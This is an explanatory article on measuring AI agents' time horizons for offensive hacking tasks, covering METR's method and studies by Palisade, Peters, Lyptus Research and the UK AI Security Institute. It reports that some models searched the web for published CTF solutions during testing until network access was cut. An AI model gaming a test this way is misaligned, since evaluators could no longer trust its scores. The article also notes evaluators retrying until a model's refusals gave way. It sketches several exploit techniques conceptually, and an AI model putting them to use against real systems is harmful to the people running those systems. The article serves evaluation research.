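# Time horizons for AI hacking: measuring the length of offensive cyber tasks that AI agents can complete

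## What is a time horizon, and how is it calculated?

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Task length is the working time a human expert needs, and each time horizon is defined for a particular success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue through many steps without human help.

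METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They wanted a scale that would stay useful longer than ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that stop being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. Human working time can be used to compare a weak model from 2019 with a strong one from 2025. The idea came from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 proposed rating AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. Other researchers soon applied METR's method to hacking. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) computed a time horizon from a hacking competition held in March 2025.

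A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split the work among many people or many copies of a model. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

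### Terms from hacking

Hackers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or its setup. An exploit is code or a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to give the attacker something useful, such as control of the machine.

Most tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the solver must break into a program, a website or an encrypted file and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses Cybench, a well-known collection of challenges from four competitions. They cover cryptography, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and attacks on websites and compiled programs. CTF challenges are practical for measuring time horizons because a computer can check whether the flag is correct, and competition records show how quickly people solved them.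 In Cybench, the first-blood time, which is how long the first team took to solve a challenge, ranges from under five minutes to over 24 hours.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also distinguishes narrow tasks from cyber ranges. A narrow task is a self-contained test of one hacking skill, such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where the agent must carry out a multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps. AISI calculates its time horizons only from narrow tasks, because it has many of them with known human completion times and only two ranges.

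A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and returns their results. In the simple scaffold METR used for most models in 2025, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. That limit is usually a token budget, a cap on the text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of one). A horizon holds only for a particular scaffold, budget and set of tasks. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that, with 2.5 million tokens per task and in AISI's testing setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow suite.

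### Tasks, people and agents

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of software work that took 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a collection named HCAST, took between a minute and 30 hours and covered software engineering, machine learning, general reasoning and cybersecurity, including CTF challenges. The remaining seven were eight-hour research problems in machine learning. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

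METR then timed its contractors and staff on the tasks. They were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they used the same tools as the agents. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. This mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average, and METR found that it predicted the agents' success better. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. A later section discusses how much such estimates and other weaknesses in the human timings affect the results.

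Then each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, and for tasks with a graded score, METR set a threshold that matched human performance. On the eight-hour research problems, for example, an agent had to reach the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on them.

### Fitting the curve

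For each agent there is now a list of tasks, each with a human time and a record of successes and failures. The success rate falls as the human time grows, and METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. The logarithms have base 2, so they count doublings. When t equals h₅₀, the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. A separate fit for each agent finds the h₅₀ and b that make its observed successes and failures most probable. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

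Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best publicly available model when METR first released its results, came very close to this, with 59 and 15. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b (log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)

At 80% the odds p/(1 − p) are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. From 15 minutes to 60 is two doublings. So b = 1.386 / 2 = 0.69. With this slope the formula happens to become very simple: the odds of success are 60 divided by the task's length in minutes. A two-hour task has odds of 1 to 2, a chance of one in three, and an eight-hour task has odds of 1 to 8, or 11%. In the other direction, the 90% horizon is 6.7 minutes and the 99% horizon 36 seconds. For any success rate p the horizon is

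hₚ = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the same relation with natural logarithms, which makes the slope in this example 1.

The smaller the slope b, the further the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to slopes between 0.69 and 0.54. They preferred 50% as the main figure because it is the easiest to estimate. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many very short tasks, almost none of them faulty, because at a true failure rate of 1%, a few broken tasks would cause most of the observed failures.

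Agents sometimes fail very short tasks, and these failures flatten the slope of the whole fitted curve because the logistic function allows for almost none. In the March note, METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model of early 2026, and counted every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only improve the agent's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

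A 50% success rate could mean that the agent solves half of all tasks of that length every time and never solves the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR's example falls in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

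### From horizons to a doubling time

METR then plotted the logarithm of each model's time horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time. The horizon calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't guarantee that the points will fall along a line.

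Two horizons are enough for a rough doubling time. If the horizon was h₁ at one date and h₂ at a later one, then

doubling time = (time between the dates) / log₂(h₂ / h₁)

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which gives a doubling time of 6.3 months. The regression through all the leading models gave 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The two-point estimate is shorter because o3 was above the trend, and with only two points, anything unusual about either model directly affects the result.

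METR found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues saw hints of faster growth from 2024, and METR (2026), using a larger suite of 228 tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. By November 2026, METR was describing capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

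The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for models raises every model's horizon but changes the slope of the trend line little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, propagated the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

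### The link with exam design

METR borrowed its curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, explains the problem with a maths exam of 50 questions that 200 students take. The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to ability, since it depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory instead gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, places both on one scale and estimates them together from the whole table of right and wrong answers. In the common two-parameter version,

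chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (ability − difficulty)))

where a is a property of the question: how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

In METR's version, the agents are the students and the tasks are the questions, with two changes. First, METR sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the human time instead of estimating it from the results. An agent's ability is then the logarithm of its 50% horizon, so it can be converted to minutes or hours. Second, METR fits a slope for each agent rather than for each task. One advantage is that each agent's horizon depends only on its own results, while in the standard method a new test taker can shift everyone's score. However, METR's method assumes that difficulty for a machine rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

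Liu and colleagues tested that assumption by estimating task difficulty from the models' results and only then comparing it with human times. They found a strong straight-line relation that accounts for 81% of the variation, with each additional unit of difficulty multiplying human time by 2.26. They also estimated a doubling time of about six months. Their findings are not fully independent of METR's, because they used METR's own 170 tasks to link their difficulty scale to human time.

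Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time to curve. On METR's 228 tasks, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hacking suite may have flat stretches in other places, and a horizon that rose quickly through one would look like a larger gain in skill than it was.

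There is a separate dispute about the 80% horizon. The LessWrong critic distinguished the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average chance over all tasks of that length. At the 80% level, the average over all tasks is lower, because very hard tasks pull it down more than very easy ones can raise it. The critic concluded that METR was reporting the more flattering of the two and overstating 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. A METR researcher replied that METR fits the curve to attempts on all tasks at each length, including the hard ones, so it comes closer to the average over tasks. The critic conceded that point. A statistician who works with METR had meanwhile built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so estimates at this level are quite uncertain.

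### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, asked what process would make success fall with length in the first place. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. This is the mathematics of radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon becomes a half-life:

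p(t) = 2^(−t / h₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. A natural interpretation is that a task is a chain of small steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The half-life model has one parameter per agent, while METR's curve has two, so the half-life model predicts a fixed ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. That ratio is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, which gives an agent with a 50% horizon of an hour an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had found a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered within the noise. But across all METR's models, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, giving ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, all below the prediction. Some of that gap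 came from a penalty in METR's fitting procedure, which made the curves too flat and the 80% horizons too short until it was removed in March 2026. Even after the correction, the results did not fit the model's assumption of a constant failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a ratio of about 0.1, though its curve is also the least certain because its 50% horizon is so close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

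Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds one number, k, to the half-life formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t / h₅₀)^k)

When k = 1, this is the same as Ord's model. When k is below 1, the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is more likely to get through the rest. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew his assumption of a constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

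The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot far from it. The table shows the chance of success under each curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The logistic and Weibull columns use slopes that also give an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

| Task length (human time) | Logistic, b = 0.69 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% | 80% |
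| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% | 2% |

On an eight-hour task, the logistic curve predicts that the agent will succeed about once in nine attempts, while a constant failure rate predicts one success in 256. METR's data do not rule out either the logistic or the Weibull curve. Hamilton compared the two on 14 AI models, and each fit better on seven. Ord estimated that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic's, and concluded that horizons at the reliability that much useful work requires are "deeply uncertain".

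Even a k below 1 does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Tasks of equal length may differ in how likely the agent is to fail in each minute. The agent then fails quickly on the riskier tasks and the safer ones remain, so the combined failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes it precise, showing that a time-horizon curve cannot separate the two explanations and that doing so takes repeated runs of the same tasks. Repeated runs do show that tasks of equal length differ a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a logistic curve with independent attempts predicts about 60%. When an agent has an 11% chance of success on eight-hour tasks, the outcome therefore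 depends mostly on which task it gets, and running it nine times on the same task is a poor substitute for a longer horizon.

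## What have independent researchers measured for hacking tasks?

In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, put the 50% horizon of AI agents on hacking challenges at about an hour. Two months later Sean Peters, a software engineer in Australia, put it at six minutes, using newer models. Peters later founded a small group called Lyptus Research, which reported 3.2 hours in April 2026. The first two estimates differ about tenfold because Palisade and Peters used different challenges, timed different people and gave the agents different amounts of room to work, all of which affect the measured horizon.

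### A horizon from an open competition

Palisade suspected that testers often underrate AI hackers, and *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* gives two examples. Researchers at Meta had reported a 5% success rate on buffer overflows, attacks that write past the end of a block of memory, but Google's Project Zero team reached 100% after some straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a collection of beginner challenges, the published success rate for GPT-4o was 40%. Palisade's researchers spent five weeks improving the agent around the model and reached 92%. Researchers call this work elicitation. Palisade crowdsourced it by offering $7,500 in prizes and inviting outside developers to enter their agents in two hacking competitions alongside human teams.

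The AI vs. Humans competition ran for 48 hours in mid-March 2025 and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. Palisade had set the difficulty so that one of its agents would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The same score went to a startup that had worked on its agent for about 500 hours, an individual who had built one in 17 hours, and Palisade, which used Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, with an added prompt about CTF challenges. The best agent finished 20th out of 403 registered teams. Palisade couldn't calculate a useful time horizon from these results, because fitting a logistic curve to find the task length at which agents succeed half the time requires failures as well as successes.

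Cyber Apocalypse, an annual competition that began a week later, was much harder. It had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. Only two AI teams entered. The startup's agent, CAI, solved 20 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with a remote machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffolds to do. CAI ranked 859th, in about the top 10% of all registered teams, but around half of those teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, CAI was in the top 21%.

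For the human time on each challenge, Palisade used a measure from Hack The Box, the company that hosts the competition. It counts the time from when a participant first downloads the files or starts the challenge's server until they submit the flag. Using these times, Palisade estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour. This is consistent with the agents failing most of the 62 challenges, because many of the challenges took people longer than an hour.

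The human baseline for Palisade's one-hour estimate is not entirely clear. Palisade describes it in the text as an hour of effort from a median CTF participant, but the chart with the estimate uses human times from the top 1% of teams, roughly the best 80. A median participant and a top team would take very different times on the same challenge. They also solve different challenges, since weaker teams leave no times for the hard ones. Palisade recalculated the horizon with other definitions of an expert, from elite teams to broader groups, and reported that the estimates kept a similar order of magnitude. Such estimates could still differ by a factor of three, which is about eight months of progress if horizons double every five months.

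The agents' success rate on one-hour challenges was 50%, which is too low to call reliable, as Palisade did. The estimate also covers a single point in time, for agents that differed in both their models and their scaffolds, so it gives no growth rate. Measuring growth required running old and new models on the same tasks.

### From one-second commands to 25-hour challenges

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) measured time horizons for hacking using nine models and 552 tasks. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters was teaching himself AI safety research at the time and paid for the runs himself, which explains several of the study's shortcuts.

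Nearly two-thirds of the tasks were short command-line exercises rather than real hacking. Peters wrote 200 of them, a set he named CyBashBench, which take an expert between one and 30 seconds. In some the model has to write a whole command, and in others it fills in a missing option or picks the right command from four. Another 162 came from NL2Bash, a dataset of plain-English instructions to translate into commands, with times from four seconds to four minutes. Peters needed these short tasks for weak models such as GPT-2, which has no chance on a real hacking challenge. If a model fails every task, the logistic curve fitted to its results has no definite position.

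The other 190 tasks were CTF challenges in three sets of increasing difficulty. InterCode-CTF supplied 100 from a competition for school students, with times from ten seconds to ten minutes. In one, a server encrypts every message by combining it with the same stream of key bytes using XOR, an operation that cancels itself out when applied twice with the same value. The solver sends the server a known text, XORs that text with the reply to recover the key stream, and uses it to decrypt the flag.

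NYU CTF Bench supplied 50 challenges from a competition for university students, with times from two minutes to six hours. A typical one uses a version of the RC4 cipher with a bug in the code that swaps two entries in its internal table. The bug gradually fills the table with zeros. RC4 encrypts a message by XORing it with values from the table, and XOR with zero changes nothing, so an attacker who sends enough data through the cipher eventually sees messages come out unencrypted.

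The last 40 challenges came from Cybench. In one, a web service keeps a compact record of the keys it has accepted by marking a few dozen bits for each key. The attacker finds a published pair of inputs that mark the same bits and registers the harmless one. The service then treats the other as already known and grants administrator access. The first team to solve this challenge took about seven and a half hours, and the hardest Cybench challenge took 25 hours.

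Only the Cybench times came from records of real people. For the short terminal exercises, Peters timed himself on a sample and estimated the rest. For NL2Bash and the two easier CTF sets, he set a few anchor times by hand, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate more tasks, corrected the results and repeated the process. He isn't a security professional, and he wrote that he relied more on the AI as the tasks got longer and more complex. The best models had 50% time horizons of around six minutes, and many of the tasks near that length were InterCode-CTF challenges whose lengths were partly estimated by an AI. The CTF estimates also used Cybench's first-blood times as their reference, and Peters later agreed with a commenter that this could be a large part of why his horizons were so short.

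Each model had one attempt at each task. On CTF challenges, the agent could make 15 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) in InterCode-CTF and 25 in the other two sets. The 25-call limit also applied to the challenge that took the first human team 25 hours.

With this setup, the best models of 2025 reached a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software tasks. The horizons of the leading models doubled roughly every five months, and a straight line on the logarithmic plot explained 94% of the variation in their horizons. Peters also checked each model's curve with McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares the curve's fit with that of a model that predicts the same success rate for every task. The values were between 0.25 and 0.40, which is good by the usual standards for that measure.

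### The surprise lead of o4-mini

The model with the longest horizon was o4-mini, slightly ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had released o4-mini, a small and cheap model, on the same day as its flagship, o3. Peters went through the logs, found no obvious errors in the grading or the test environment, and concluded that o4-mini had simply solved a few more tasks. The difference was most likely due to chance.

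A rough calculation supports him. If a model attempts 20 tasks near its horizon once each, with an even chance on each, the number it solves will typically vary by about two either way, so its observed success rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, a shift of 11 points near the middle corresponds to about two-thirds of a doubling. Two equally capable models could easily have measured horizons that differ by a factor of 1.5. Tasks longer than about ten minutes were scarce in Peters's set, so few tasks constrained the curves fitted to the strongest models. He suggested five attempts per model on a larger set of tasks lasting an hour or more.

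The grading may also have contributed. Many different commands can do the same job, so Peters had o4-mini judge whether each answer to the 362 command tasks was equivalent to the correct one. It therefore graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. Peters lists errors by the AI grader among the study's weaknesses, though there was no sign in the logs that they favoured o4-mini. Any such bias would not affect the doubling time, because he left o4-mini out of the trend, which he fitted to seven models that he classed as state of the art when they appeared.

 

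GPT-2 is the weak point of the trend. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on all the CTF challenges without running them, which is fair because neither model can use tools. Their horizons therefore depend entirely on the terminal exercises. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, it was about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. The shortest task in the set takes one second, so the trend line places GPT-2 well below anything Peters tested, where estimates depend more on the assumed curve's shape than on the data. If GPT-2's horizon were one second, the same six-minute endpoint would imply a doubling time of 7.9 months.

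Peters named two other problems that could have raised the scores. All the CTF challenges were public, and models had almost certainly seen some of them, perhaps with solutions, during training. He cited research in which such contamination added up to 14 percentage points on some tests and nothing on others. Several times he caught models searching the web for published solutions, until he restricted their network access. The tight limits on tool calls tended to lower the scores. In his November 2025 note *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters added that all his longer tasks were competition puzzles, which are only a narrow part of offensive work.

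### Professional hackers supply the times

The November note also included a plan for a better study. Peters and Jack Payne, a recent graduate who had worked as a machine learning engineer, intended to add tasks from real software, make three to five attempts per task and pay security professionals for the time estimates. The resulting study, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, came out in April 2026. Payne, the first author, built the test software and managed the human study. Two grants totalling $73,000 paid for the work, and the group overspent, according to Lyptus Research's funding appeal, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*.

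Lyptus kept Peters's five task sets and added two. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit known vulnerabilities in real web applications, taken from the public CVE catalogue. In CyberGym, the agent gets a real program with a known memory flaw and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The final dataset had 291 tasks, about half as many as Peters used in 2025.

Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human times, and Lyptus kept transcripts of how tasks were completed. Its advertisement, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills, such as attacking compiled programs. Peters's account of the grants on Manifund, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, puts the payments to these experts at about $10,000. At $100 an hour, that would buy 100 hours, compared with the 2,529 hours behind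 METR's original suite. That can't have covered a full attempt by a professional at every task, so the human times still depend heavily on estimates.

Even so, these are better grounded than the 2025 estimates. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who had recommended both grants, judged the baselines and time estimates reasonable, which he said was less common than people might think. He had an interest in the project's success, but he also knew unusually well how such time estimates can be wrong.

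Lyptus tested fifteen models, from GPT-2 to four released in 2026, and allowed each two million tokens per task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the results in his newsletter, *Import AI 452*: the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours, both above the two trend lines. Lyptus treats these figures as lower bounds, partly because GPT-5.3 Codex did much better on the tasks it had failed when it retried them with a larger token budget.

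The endpoints give nearly the same doubling time as the 9.8-month figure. GPT-2 had a horizon of 30 seconds in the Lyptus study, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6, released seven years later, had a horizon of three hours. That is a 360-fold increase, or 8.5 doublings, at 9.9 months per doubling.

If growth since 2024 has been much faster than the average, growth before 2024 must have been slower. Extrapolating back from 3.2 hours at 5.7 months per doubling gives a horizon of about 12 minutes in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Growing from 30 seconds to 12 minutes in the five years before that takes about four and a half doublings, or more than 13 months for each. This reconstruction is rough, but it shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. The estimate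 for the slower early years is also based on only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Lyptus also tested GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. This lag happens to equal the doubling time since 2024, so on the trend line an open-weight model has about half the horizon of the best closed model of the same date. The lag matters for security because a company can monitor how people use a model it hosts and cut off attackers, but nobody can do this once an attacker has downloaded the model.

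A lag in months is less sensitive to errors in human time estimates than a horizon in hours. If Lyptus had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but GLM-5 would still be the same number of months behind the closed models. AISI has since made a similar comparison without using human times. On 70 of its narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, the newer GLM-5.2 performed about as well at each level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This broadly agrees with Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months, although each figure depends on a particular model and its release date.

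Other independent work in 2026 has compared agents directly with people instead of calculating time horizons. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They argue that future tests should include active defenders, despite the cost, because earlier, simpler test settings are now too easy for AI agents.

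### Why the series cannot be joined

Peters's figure and the Lyptus figure look like two points on one line. They share a founder, a method and five task sets. From 6 minutes to 3.2 hours is a 32-fold increase, which is exactly five doublings. The newest model in Peters's study came out in June 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, eight months later. The formula for a doubling time then gives

8 months / log₂(192 / 6) = 8 / 5 = 1.6 months

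Neither study found growth close to that pace. If the horizon had doubled every five months, as Peters estimated, it would have grown from 6 minutes to about 18. Extrapolating back from Opus 4.6 at the Lyptus rate of one doubling every 5.7 months gives about 72 minutes for the best models of June 2025, twelve times what Peters measured. The real gap is probably a little smaller, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend line, but most of the apparent leap comes from the change in measurement.

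Palisade's estimate makes the problem more obvious. If it belonged to the same series, the horizon would have dropped from an hour in March 2025 to six minutes in June. Calculating a doubling time from Palisade's hour and the 3.2 hours of February 2026 gives a plausible 6.6 months, but that figure is no more valid than the 1.6 months, because the human times come from different people solving different challenges.

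Some of the growth between the two later studies was real. Peters noted in November 2025 that the success rate of OpenAI's models on CVE-Bench had risen from 40% with GPT-5 in August to 80% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Lyptus also let the agents do far more work than 25 tool calls allow, and it changed the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The ranges for each set show the size of that last change. The Lyptus column comes from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study.

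| Task set | Human times in Peters's study (2025) | Human times in the Lyptus study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
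| CVE-Bench | not used | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | not used | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

The shortest time for an InterCode-CTF challenge is four and a half minutes in Lyptus's data, up from ten seconds, and the shortest for a Cybench challenge is 37 minutes, up from two minutes. Lyptus used fewer tasks, so it may have dropped some of the easiest ones, but that is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the longest InterCode-CTF time also quadrupled.

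The change in human times made the short tasks longer and the longest tasks shorter. Peters's scale ran from one second to 25 hours, more than 16 doublings, while the Lyptus scale runs from five seconds to 6.8 hours, about 12 doublings. The same progress by the same models covers fewer doublings on the Lyptus scale, so the doubling time comes out longer. Lengthening every human time by the same factor would have raised every horizon without changing the doubling time.

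The two studies' estimates of the doubling time differ by nearly a factor of two over the same period. For models since 2019, Peters found five months and Lyptus found 9.8 months. Lyptus also found 5.7 months, which is close to Peters's estimate, but that figure covers only models since 2024. GPT-2 accounts for much of the difference in the estimates since 2019. Peters's trend line implies a horizon of a few hundredths of a second for it, while Lyptus measured 30 seconds.

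The proper way to connect two series is to run the same models in both and compare each model's horizons. Peters and Lyptus share five models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding older models is getting harder because AI companies withdraw them. In 2025, Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and the early Claude and Gemini models, but they were no longer publicly available. As a result, neither series includes a model from 2023, the year just before the Lyptus trend steepens.

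## What has the UK AI Security Institute measured?

AISI has run its own hacking tasks on successive AI models since late 2023, so it can compare old and new models without combining results from different groups. In December 2025 it reported that the time horizon for hacking was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and in May it reported that two new models were well above both trend lines. AISI has published little about the individual tasks, so outsiders can't check most of these results.

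### Private tasks and unreleased models

By July 2026 AISI's narrow suite had 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For comparisons with older models, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography.

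AISI doesn't disclose the details of high-risk tasks, to prevent misuse. This also makes it less likely that models saw the solutions during training, as they may have with Peters's public challenges. But nobody outside AISI can look for broken tasks or question the time it assigned to a particular one.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks, which would be at least 24 tasks in a suite of 70, or 33 in a suite of 96. Experts estimated how long the remaining tasks would take. The horizons in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) relied on expert estimates alone.

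AISI also has access to models that the public can't use yet. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment, and its findings inform policy and help companies strengthen their safeguards. Companies let AISI run particular checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Safeguards can lower a model's score by making it refuse tasks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a narrow task, AISI retried until it complied.

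Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and the newer one did better on AISI's cyber tests. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release. This complicates a trend line that has one release date for each model, because one model name can cover several systems of different ability.

### What does a 16-minute horizon mean?

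As an example of how to read its results, AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, subject to several conditions. This estimate comes from a curve fitted to all the model's results, so failures on much longer tasks affect it, and Sonnet 4.5 need not have attempted any task that takes exactly 16 minutes.

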